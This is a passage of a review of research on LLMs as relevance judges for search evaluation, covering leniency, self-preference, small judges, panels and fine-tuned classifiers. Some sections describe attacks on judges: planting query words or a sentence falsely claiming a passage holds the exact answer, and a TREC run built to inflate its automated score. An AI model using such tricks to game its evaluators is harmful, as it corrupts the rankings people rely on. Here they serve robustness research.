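Command-R+ is a poor choice for finding examples of relevant passages to train a search engine, because more than half of its "relevant" labels are wrong. It might be better than GPT-4o for safely discarding irrelevant passages, although it would discard few. The table leaves out the four smaller models, so we can't tell from it whether a larger model's "relevant" labels are more reliable than those of a smaller model from the same provider.

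### Planted query words

Alaofi and colleagues examined cases where the judges and the assessors disagreed, and noticed that many false positives contained the query's words without answering it. On average, GPT-4's false positives contained 80% of the query words, compared with 69% for its true negatives. The difference was in the same direction for all nine models. This doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, since a passage that shares words with a query is often on the same topic and harder to grade.

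To test for a causal effect, the researchers inserted query words into passages that should always receive a 0. Some were 100 random English words, and others were real passages that both the assessor and the model had already labelled non-relevant. The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words at a separate position.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the highest grade, 3, to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the whole query. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts. On real passages, planted words raised the grade more often, but usually only to 1. GPT-4o made few errors, especially on random text.

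The larger models did better on the whole, but GPT-4's result shows that a large, expensive model can still fail badly under a simple prompt. Size helped more clearly in a related test, where each passage began with a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. Every large model except Command-R+ graded all the random text 0 in that test.

Agreement with people was only a rough guide to these failures. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, kappa correlated at −0.68 with the average error on the keyword tests and −0.58 with the error on the false-claim tests, so it accounts for less than half of the variation in either. The basic prompt, for instance, had a high kappa but handled planted words badly. A normal test collection probably contains too few such passages for this weakness to lower kappa much, but a web search engine must handle many pages stuffed with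 popular search terms.

### Length and surface cues in small judges

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, studied four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. These are the results on DL 2020 with four grades:

| Model | Graded higher than people did | Graded lower | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 8% | +0.69 |
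| Gemma-3-4B | 67% | 5% | +0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 7% | +0.65 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45% | 7% | +0.52 |

The imbalance between the first two columns exaggerates the bias, because people gave most of these passages a 0 and any error on a 0 is upwards. The mean errors are better evidence, and they are large for a 0-to-3 scale. The largest of the four models was the least lenient, but the smallest was not the most lenient. The models also come from four developers, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

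The models' confidence was almost as high for false positives as for true positives. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to the label it gave, and on average this was at most 0.04 lower for false positives. Sending only the low-confidence labels to a person would therefore leave most of the false positives in place.

The researchers also had the models choose the better of two passages, and showed each pair in both orders. The choice changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs. So these small judges often failed to tell two passages apart but rarely ranked the worse one higher, which fits the earlier finding that weak judges shrink the differences between systems more than they reverse them.

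The team tested the effect of length and style by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Active and passive versions received nearly the same grades. All four models gave shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening passages raised the grades of those that had scored low but sometimes lowered the grades of those that had scored high.

The result for longer versions is hard to interpret because a passage labelled 0 can only move up and one labelled 3 can only move down, so random label changes would produce the same pattern. The drop for shorter versions is more convincing, although Gemini also checked the rewrites and may have missed lost details. GPT-4o's stable grades in the earlier summarisation study suggest that larger judges may be less sensitive to length, but none of these studies compared a large and a small model from the same family on the same rewrites.

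Another experiment separated meaning from vocabulary. The researchers took passages that both people and the model had graded non-relevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- an answer without the query's words, which said that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size
- a sentence that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together
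- the query itself

When the answer was added to the passages, most models graded them 1 or 2 and rarely 3. Yu and colleagues regard this as a failure to recognise relevance when the query's words are missing. But on the grading scale, a 2 means that the answer is buried in other material, which describes these passages well, so a 2 may be correct.

The other two versions are easier to interpret because neither sentence answers the query. Gemma-3-4B graded the meaningless word list about as highly as the real answer, and gave a 3 to most passages that began with the query. Qwen-3-8B mostly gave a 0 with the word list and was fairly robust to the query as well. Susceptibility to keywords therefore varies greatly even among models of similar size, and a buyer can test for it cheaply.

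### Do LLM judges favour LLM-based rankers?

These errors can bias a leaderboard when one kind of system returns more of the passages that cause them. BM25, a standard ranking formula that predates large language models, scores passages by the query words they contain, so it should gain from a judge that overrates such passages. Many newer systems add a re-ranker, a language model that reorders the results of a faster first search. These systems may gain because the judge and the re-ranker are similar models that make similar mistakes.

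*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports a strong bias of the second kind. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, compared BM25 and several LLM-based re-rankers with "oracle" rankings they built from the human labels. The perfect oracle sorted the 100 passages that BM25 had found by their human grades. Other oracles contained deliberate errors, such as swapping the first and last passages. The table shows nDCG@10 on DL 2019.

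| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a re-ranker with 3 billion parameters | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Re-ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.937 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.836 |

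Under human labels, both oracles beat both re-rankers, but all three judges reversed this order. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed it by a slightly wider margin than the smaller 1.5 Flash, so a larger judge didn't reduce the effect. The smallest judge, Gemini 1.0 Nano, had a kappa near 0 and gave every ranking on DL 2019 a score between 0.58 and 0.63, which made it useless for any comparison.

This test is harder than it looks because the researchers used the same human labels to build the perfect oracle and to score it, an advantage no real system could have. If the assessor gave the Thai flag passage a 3, the oracle ranks it near the top and scores well for doing so. The disagreement between assessors in Parry and colleagues' study suggests that any independent judge, including a second person, would score the oracle lower. Labels from a second group of people would show how much of the reversal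 is due to how the oracles were built.

BM25's scores also complicate the claim of a bias towards language models. BM25 gained about as much from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels (0.21) as RankT5 did (0.19), even though BM25 doesn't use a language model. Gemini may still favour language models somewhat, because it shrank the gap between the best and worst oracles to less than half its size but left 91% of the gap between BM25 and RankT5. If it had shrunk both gaps equally, RankT5's lead would have been much smaller.

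A more direct sign of favouritism within one model family comes from DL 2020. A re-ranker based on Google's FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher under human labels than the one based on Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference wasn't significant. All three Gemini judges put the Gemini re-ranker first, and its lead was significant when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. This is a single comparison, but it involves two real systems and doesn't depend on the oracles.

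The same study found no preference for text written by language models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals. When the researchers replaced the passages in the perfect oracle with rewritten ones, its score changed from 0.883 to 0.868 on DL 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 on DL 2020. Neither change was significant. So if the judge did favour LLM-based rankers, it was probably because of the passages they chose, not a machine-like style. The researchers tested only one pair of models from one family, and others might behave differently.

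Evidence from DL 2023 doesn't support a general bias towards LLM-based systems either. *JudgeBlender* (2024) groups that year's runs by the language models they used and plots their automated scores against their human ones. One judge with a single prompt overrated the best runs that used T5, or GPT and T5 together. Another judge, which graded several criteria, overrated weaker runs. When the researchers combined labels from several prompts or several models, the scores spread evenly around the human ones. Combining judges may therefore cancel opposing biases, but it can't remove leniency that all the judges share. The researchers inspected these patterns in plots and didn't test them statistically. Rahmani and colleagues' 42 sets of labels for the same track would allow a much larger test, but their paper doesn't compare types of system.

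### When a system contains the judge

A contestant can also run the judge before submitting and return only the passages the judge grades highly. The judge then accepts every passage in that system's results, including the irrelevant ones, so its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 1, and the system's score is 1 regardless of how many results are actually relevant.

Suppose 30% of the candidate passages are relevant. If a system returns only the passages that Judge A flags, 63% of its results will be relevant, which is Judge A's precision. If it uses Judge B instead, 36% will be relevant. Both systems improve on 30%, the first by much more, but each gets a perfect score from the judge it used.

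Clarke and Dietz describe a run that Clarke's team submitted to the 2024 RAG track to show that the automated evaluation could be manipulated. The team merged the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. It didn't use the organisers' exact prompt, but their evaluation tool, UMBRELA, also used GPT-4o. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

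A second run from the same team shows that using a language model to grade candidates can be legitimate. It re-ranked the track's baseline run with another relevance prompt, rising from 9th to 4th place under human labels and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. Banning the technique would therefore exclude real improvements.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing this by re-ranking all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's labels. They compared the leaderboard based on UMBRELA's judgments with the one based on human judgments.

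| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ranked systems, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA's labels reversed seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

The simulation is a worst case, because each system used exactly the labels that later scored it. Re-ranking also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder for people to order consistently. The twelve leading systems are within 0.04 of one another under human labels, so part of the fall in tau may come from uncertainty in the human ranking. The inflated scores are much harder to explain this way. A system would also gain nothing on this leaderboard from finding better passages than UMBRELA can recognise.

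A larger judge reduces the harm but doesn't solve the problem if contestants can use the same model. The comparison of Judges A and B shows that a system that copies a better judge returns more passages that are really relevant. Keeping the judge's prompt secret would help less than it might seem, since Clarke's team succeeded with a different prompt. People still have to label some queries to check whether a high score is real.

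### Judges built from re-rankers

Re-rankers and judges do almost the same job, so one can turn a re-ranker into a judge by calling every passage above some score relevant. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, did this with eight models from three families. MonoT5 and RankLLaMA produce a score directly, while Rank1 writes out its reasoning first. Some of these models can also give a "true" or "false" label directly, and these are their results on DL 2022 with such labels:

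| Judge | Parameters | Kappa, two grades | Tau, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5-base | 220 million | 0.239 | 0.810 |
| monoT5-large | 770 million | 0.246 | 0.825 |
| monoT5-3B | 3 billion | 0.279 | 0.879 |
| Rank1-7B | 7 billion | 0.425 | 0.922 |
| Rank1-14B | 14 billion | 0.421 | 0.937 |
| Rank1-32B | 32 billion | 0.420 | 0.927 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | not public | 0.421 | 0.905 |

Size helps within monoT5 but makes no clear difference within Rank1 above 7 billion parameters. On this collection, Rank1-7B matches UMBRELA with GPT-4o on both measures, but UMBRELA does better on some of the other collections.

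Each of these judges was clearly biased, tending to give the best scores to its own re-ranker and to others from its family. Meng and colleagues had each judge score nine runs: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the 13B judge reversed that order.

A judge inevitably favours its own re-ranker here, because the re-ranker sorts passages by a score and the judge labels the highest-scoring ones relevant, so the ranking contains no mistakes by the judge's labels. A judge's preference for other re-rankers in its family is more informative, because those models could have scored the passages differently. MonoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also rated each other's families second best, and rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25 alone. Similar training may be one reason, since both learned to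 rank passages without written reasoning. Larger judges showed the same preferences as smaller ones.

Judges based on monoT5 and RankLLaMA often overrated BM25, while those based on Rank1 and UMBRELA scored it accurately. monoT5 and RankLLaMA may rely more on matching words, which could explain the difference, but the study didn't test this. A team comparing its new system with BM25 might therefore see too small a gain with one judge, and too large a gain with another from the same family as the new system.

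### Labels that fill only the gaps

Old test collections have gaps, so a new system may return passages that no assessor graded. These usually count as irrelevant, which puts the new system at a disadvantage. Having an LLM judge label only the missing passages may be economical, but it can produce errors that differ between systems even when the judge treats all systems alike.

Suppose that people graded all the results of an old system, of which 60% are relevant, and none of the results of a new one, of which 50% are relevant. If Judge B grades the new system's results, its leniency raises only that system's score, to 0.70 against 0.60 for the old one, so the worse system ranks higher. If half of the new system's results already have human labels and Judge B grades the rest, the two systems tie at 0.60. If Judge B relabels everything, its leniency raises both scores, to 0.72 for the old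 system and 0.70 for the new one, and the order is right again.

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues found this effect in a 2023 TREC track on conversational search (*Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*). For each of 28 runs, they removed the human labels of passages that only that run had returned, filled the gaps with an LLM judge, and checked how far the run moved on the leaderboard. With GPT-3.5, which gave higher grades than people did, runs moved further when more of their top ten passages lacked human labels.

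With a Llama judge, runs stayed close to their original places, apparently regardless of the size of the gaps. The Llama models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a small judge can fill gaps well if its grades are close to the human ones. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute the result to Llama's closer agreement with people. That fits their fine-tuned models, which reached a two-grade kappa of up to 0.73 on test passages, compared with 0.54 for the best GPT-3.5 setting. But the paper elsewhere describes the gap-filling judge as working without examples, so it is somewhat unclear which version produced the result. The fine-tuned models had also learned from human labels for the same queries, an advantage a judge wouldn't have on a new collection.

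The researchers recommend relabelling the whole pool. When GPT-3.5 did this with one example in the prompt, its two-grade kappa with the human labels was only 0.27, but the ranking of runs by nDCG@5 had a tau of 0.85 with the human ranking. Relabelling costs more than filling gaps and discards human labels that are individually better than the new ones, but it is safer with a lenient judge because the same errors then apply to all systems.

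### The same labels under different metrics

The metric also affects how much damage a judge's errors do. Fernandes and colleagues compared 15 search systems on their Brazilian legal collection under four metrics. Recall here is the share of all known relevant documents that appear in the first ten results. The last four columns show tau with the leaderboard built from the auditors' combined grades.

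| Judge and prompt | Mean error (scale 0–2) | nDCG@10 | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, simple | +0.08 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rationale | +0.18 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini, simple | +0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 mini, rationale | +0.45 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sabiazinho-4, simple | +0.47 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
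| Sabiazinho-4, rationale | +0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The least lenient judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simple prompt, had the lowest tau on nDCG@10 and MRR. GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 overrated documents by about half a grade but still ranked the systems better on MRR. Someone who chose a judge for its low average error would have picked one of the worse judges for ranking systems.

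The systems' scores support the earlier explanation that precision has low taus because the true gaps are small. Under the auditors' grades, the best and worst systems differ by only 0.054 in precision, compared with 0.146 in nDCG@10 and 0.194 in MRR. One extra false positive in the top ten raises a system's precision on that query by 0.1, so a slight difference in error rates between systems can change their order. Recall has a wider range, 0.131, but a lenient judge also changes the number of documents that count as relevant, which changes how much each one found adds to a system's recall.

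With only 46 queries, most of these taus are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the queries, the 90% intervals usually extended below 0.9, even for some judges with taus above 0.9 in the table. Eight of the 15 systems were also versions of BM25, so a high tau here mostly shows that the judges could order similar systems. It is little evidence of whether they favour one type of search system over another.

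## Where do small judges match large ones?

Small judges come closest to large ones when they only have to check an answer against a known correct one. In a large study of this kind of checking, a judge with 4 billion parameters came within two percentage points of the best judge with 14 billion. Size matters more when the judge has to decide what a good answer looks like, though training on human labels for the same task can make up much of the difference.

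### Checking against an answer key

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Two "student" models answered 32,412 questions from eight public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge then marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. A program also marked them by extracting each student's final answer and comparing it with the official one. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that matched the program's.

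The judges also received the official answer. The prompt told them to compare the two final answers and ignore the student's reasoning, so a judge could mark an answer correctly even if it could not have solved the problem. It only had to recognise, for example, that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number.

Most judges did the task once with a limit of 10 tokens, which is enough for a one-word verdict, and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The last two columns of the table come from separate tests, described below, that had no answer key.

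| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy, one word | Accuracy, with reasoning | Correlation with people (summaries) | Correlation with large models (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
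| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55% | 87.2% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 billion | not tested | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

About 68% of the students' answers were correct, so a judge that marked every answer correct would score about 68%. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than that even with reasoning, and Qwen3-0.6B only matched it with one-word verdicts. Accuracy rose steeply with model size up to about 4 billion parameters and very little after that.

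The study had no judge above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show how far the best small judges are from the largest models. Larger judges may not score much higher. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark that supplies almost a third of the questions, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. A judge that has the correct letter needs little common sense to compare it with another letter, though Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. Another possible reason is that the program sometimes misread a student's answer and marked it wrong. That would also fit the errors of the top three judges, since 60% to 65% of them were cases where the judge accepted an answer that the program had rejected.

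### One word or a page of reasoning

Reasoning helped the weakest judges most and slightly hurt the strongest. Phi-4 was 2.4 points more accurate with a one-word verdict than with reasoning, and a one-word verdict also takes far less compute. The effect depended on the subject. Of the 13 judges given both tests, eight did better with one-word verdicts on mathematics, and eight did better with reasoning on general questions.

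Some individual changes were large. On WinoGrande, where the student must work out which noun a sentence refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%. On a set of reworded school mathematics problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 96% to 86%. The errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working. The judge followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the wrong result, although the prompt instructed it to ignore the steps.

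The prompt could matter as much as size. Laddha and colleagues added short role descriptions to the judges' prompts, such as a strict reviewer or a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. With a role that emphasised logic, Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts reached 89.7%, slightly above Phi-4 without a role. The supportive-teacher role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by ten points but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1. A small judge that does well with one prompt needs retesting if the prompt changes.

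### Judging without a key

The same judges also scored work that has no official answer. They rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and Laddha and colleagues compared the ratings with those of human experts. They also rated 80 two-turn conversations, with reference ratings from two much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B.

The Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison because they share a developer and a generation. With an answer key and reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B was only two points less accurate than Qwen3-14B. On summaries, its correlation with human judgments was 0.22, compared with 0.49 for the larger model, so testing only with an answer key would have made the two judges look nearly equal.

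Phi-4, the most accurate judge when given an answer key, ranked ninth on the conversations, with a correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same base model but always reasons before it answers, ranked first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that checking an answer and rating its quality draw on different abilities. But Phi-4 also had the highest correlation with people on the summaries, so it can evidently rate quality in some settings. Its conversation result is only weak evidence that it judges conversations poorly, because the test has just 80 items and measures agreement with two other models, one from the Qwen family. Still, the change in rankings is a good reason to test a judge on the actual task.

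Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters which of two responses was better. They used 50,013 pairs from 17 sources, with reference labels from people, AI models and benchmarks. They published the accuracy of four judges before any adaptation. Three of these are from the same family, and they scored 63.8% (Qwen3.5-4B), 66.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 70.8% (Qwen3.5-27B). Guessing would give 50%, so the seven-point gap between the smallest and largest of the three is substantial.

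The judges also compared the responses on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges disagreed about which response was better overall, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Agreement fell to 66% on whether the final answer was correct and to 64% on factual accuracy. An answer key supplies this information, which may be why a judge's size matters so little when it has one.

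Cao and colleagues excluded two of the 21 judges from this analysis because their attribute judgments depended heavily on which response came first. Anyone who compares pairs with a small judge should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

### Does a larger judge give steadier verdicts?

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge assessed an item twice under each of two wordings of the same instruction. The table below shows results for three sizes of Qwen3. The first number in each cell is the share of identical verdicts when the wording stayed the same, and the second is the share when it changed.

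| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| How coherent is the summary, from 1 to 5? | 0.73 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.70 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| Which response is better? | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size does not predict stability within this family. They subtract the first number from the second to isolate the effect of wording, and that effect shows no trend with size. On relevance, for instance, changing the wording lowered the three models' agreement by 0.03, 0.00 and 0.04. The researchers also set aside two of the 8B model's four results and one of the 14B model's, because when a judge often gives different answers to identical prompts, its agreement has less room to fall.

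The conclusion is right about wording but could mislead someone choosing a judge, who will face both kinds of inconsistency. Without the subtraction, the larger model was more consistent on all four tasks. Part of the difference came from replies the software could not use, which made up 11% of the 8B model's output on the last task and almost none of the 32B model's.

Small models aren't always this erratic. Llama-3-8B repeated its verdict at least 98% of the time on every task when the wording stayed the same, but it gave a third of the summaries a different coherence score when the wording changed.

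### Finding good judges without human labels

If size is an unreliable guide, a team could try to work out from the verdicts themselves which judges to trust. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this for judges that compare two models' responses. They give each model *i* a quality score sᵢ and each judge *k* a sensitivity γₖ (gamma), and assume that:

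probability that judge k prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The higher a judge's gamma, the more reliably it picks the model with the higher score, and a judge with a gamma of 0 chooses at random. A statistical fit finds the scores and gammas that best explain all the verdicts. A judge whose choices follow no pattern gets a gamma near 0 and hardly affects the ranking.

In one panel of eight judges, Qwen2.5-7B had a gamma of 1.42, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had 0.05. If one model's score is 0.5 higher than another's, the 7B judge prefers the better model 67% of the time and the 70B judge 51%. The 70B judge may have failed because the prompt forbade any reasoning, which this model normally does before it answers. A trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2 had the panel's highest gamma, 3.51. Xu and colleagues found that larger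 models tend to have higher gammas, with many exceptions.

The method needs no human labels. On 20 chatbots, its ranking had a Spearman correlation with a ranking based on human votes of 0.970 when all ten judges counted equally and 0.996 with the estimated gammas. By the formula for rho, the sum of squared rank differences fell from 40 to 6. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but this was measured against the method's own ranking from the full data, a much weaker standard than human votes.

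Gamma measures how closely a judge follows the ranking that best explains the whole panel's verdicts. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge without this bias will look unreliable. The statistical model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, but related judge models often make the same mistakes.

### Labels in place of parameters

Human labels can partly make up for a judge's small size. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes and used reference labels to learn how much each attribute should count toward the overall verdict. They learned separate weights for each of the 17 sources and tested them on held-out pairs. They trained the fine-tuned judges in the table with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

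| Judge | No adaptation | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 75.7% |

With 256 labels per source, or about 4,400 across the 17 sources, the reweighted 9B judge matched the unadapted 27B judge. Fine-tuning on that few labels hardly helped, but after fine-tuning on the full training set of about 37,500 pairs, even the 4B judge outperformed the unadapted 27B judge. Full training also reduced the gap between the 4B and 27B models from 7.0 points to 2.7.

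Reweighting reduces the number of labels needed, but it uses a lot of computation. Asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 model calls for each pair of responses. A 9B judge used this way would almost certainly use more computation than a single call to the 27B judge. A version with six attributes, also tested, would need 12 calls.

### A classifier for each query

The most specialised approach is to train a separate judge for every query. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) start with the smallest monoT5 re-ranker and train a LoRA adapter for each query on 64 to 256 passages labelled by one assessor. They use the resulting classifier only to label the remaining passages for that query.

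The researchers compared it with prompted models on the 2020 TREC collection. The prompted models used the UMBRELA prompt without examples. The last two columns give the Spearman correlation between the system rankings under human and automated labels, calculated for each query and then averaged. Each system was scored on its first 10 or 50 results.

| Judge | Parameters | Alpha, two grades | Correlation, nDCG@10 | Correlation, nDCG@50 |
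|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5, 64 labels per query | 220 million | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| monoT5, 256 labels per query | 220 million | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 229 billion | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The classifiers agreed with the assessors far more closely than any prompted model did, probably partly because a classifier can learn from the labels how the assessor read an ambiguous query, while a prompted model has to guess. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt, however, raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others.

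The result with 64 labels is easier to trust than the one with 256. The collection has about 211 judged passages per query, so 256 training labels would leave nothing to test on for an average query. Gienapp and colleagues calculated alpha on all the labels, which may include passages used in training. Even if the classifier matched all 64 of its training labels, its alpha on the other passages would be roughly 0.73, well above that of the prompted models.

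The advantage was smaller when the labels were used to rank systems. Most of the differences from the best prompted models were not statistically significant with nDCG@10, but all were significant with nDCG@50. At 64 labels for each of the 54 queries, the method needs about 3,500 human labels, compared with 11,400 in the full collection. It works well for extending an existing collection, but it can't label documents for a query that has no human labels. It was also less precise on news articles, which differ from the web passages monoT5 was trained on. With at most 256 training labels, only 70% to 75% of the news articles that the classifiers labeled relevant were relevant.

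### One trained judge for many queries

A fine-tuned judge that works on any query is more convenient, but results have been uneven. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B entries in the LLMJudge challenge varied in quality, and the one that almost matched GPT-4o had been trained on about 55,000 human labels. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues' fine-tuned models agreed closely with people, but they, like Gienapp's classifiers, had been trained on labels for the same queries they judged. That may explain much of the success in both cases.

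Re-rankers are another option. Meng and colleagues tested them as judges on five TREC collections from 2019 to 2023. The table gives averages over the five years, calculated from their published results.

| Judge | Kappa, two grades | Tau, MAP | Tau, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5, 220 million | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Rank1, 7 billion | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
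| Rank1, 32 billion | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Rank1-7B is nearly as good as GPT-4o here and needs no new human labels. Its skill comes partly from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model whose written reasoning about search results was used to train it. Writing out its own reasoning also makes Rank1-7B slower and more expensive than its size suggests. MonoT5 answers with one word but was less dependable. Its smallest version's tau for MRR fell from 0.84 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023, after TREC had moved to a larger and newer set of passages. Re-rankers also favour search systems built on models like themselves, so they can be biased even when their average accuracy is high.

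### Panels of small judges

A panel combines several small judges and needs no human labels. If three judges were each 89.5% accurate and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61% accuracy, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone, and took about three times the computation. The judges mostly made mistakes on the same answers, which would happen if the program had marked those answers wrongly.

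Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made the results worse. Each judge saw the others' arguments and could revise its verdict over up to five rounds. In the cases the paper highlights, final accuracy was 0.7 to 3.3 points below that of the panel's best member. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, the copy that was right switched to a wrong verdict after seeing the others' arguments in 35% to 40% of cases.

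Panels can still help when their members differ more. JudgeBlender's combined labels treated different types of search system more evenly than its single judges did, and the weighted panels of Xu and colleagues came closer to human rankings. But even large models from different companies share many errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli of nine leading models from seven families, in which the nine votes together gave about as much information as two independent votes.

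### What the successful small judges had in common

The small judges that did well had help where large models have an advantage. An answer key removes the need to work out the answer, and local labels provide examples of what a particular group of people wants. There is much less evidence for using a small model to compare open-ended answers on new subjects without either kind of help.

A narrow task also helps, because the benefits of an answer key or task-specific training don't reliably carry over to other work. Qwen2.5-7B's one-word verdicts were right on 96% of the mathematics answers but only 59% of the general ones, even though it had an answer key for both. A classifier that Gienapp and colleagues trained for one query should not be used to label passages for another, even a similar one. The labels therefore have to come from the same kind of items that the judge will see in use,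 and a team that changes the task needs new ones.

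## Can a small model screen items before a larger model or a person sees them?

A small model can be a good screener if it rarely discards a relevant item, even if it passes on many irrelevant ones. Both cheap and expensive models have met that standard on some collections and fallen far short of it on others. Most of the evidence comes from research on using language models to select papers for literature reviews. In one comparison, a cheap model found every relevant paper for one review but missed a fifth of them for another.

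### Why a lenient judge can screen well

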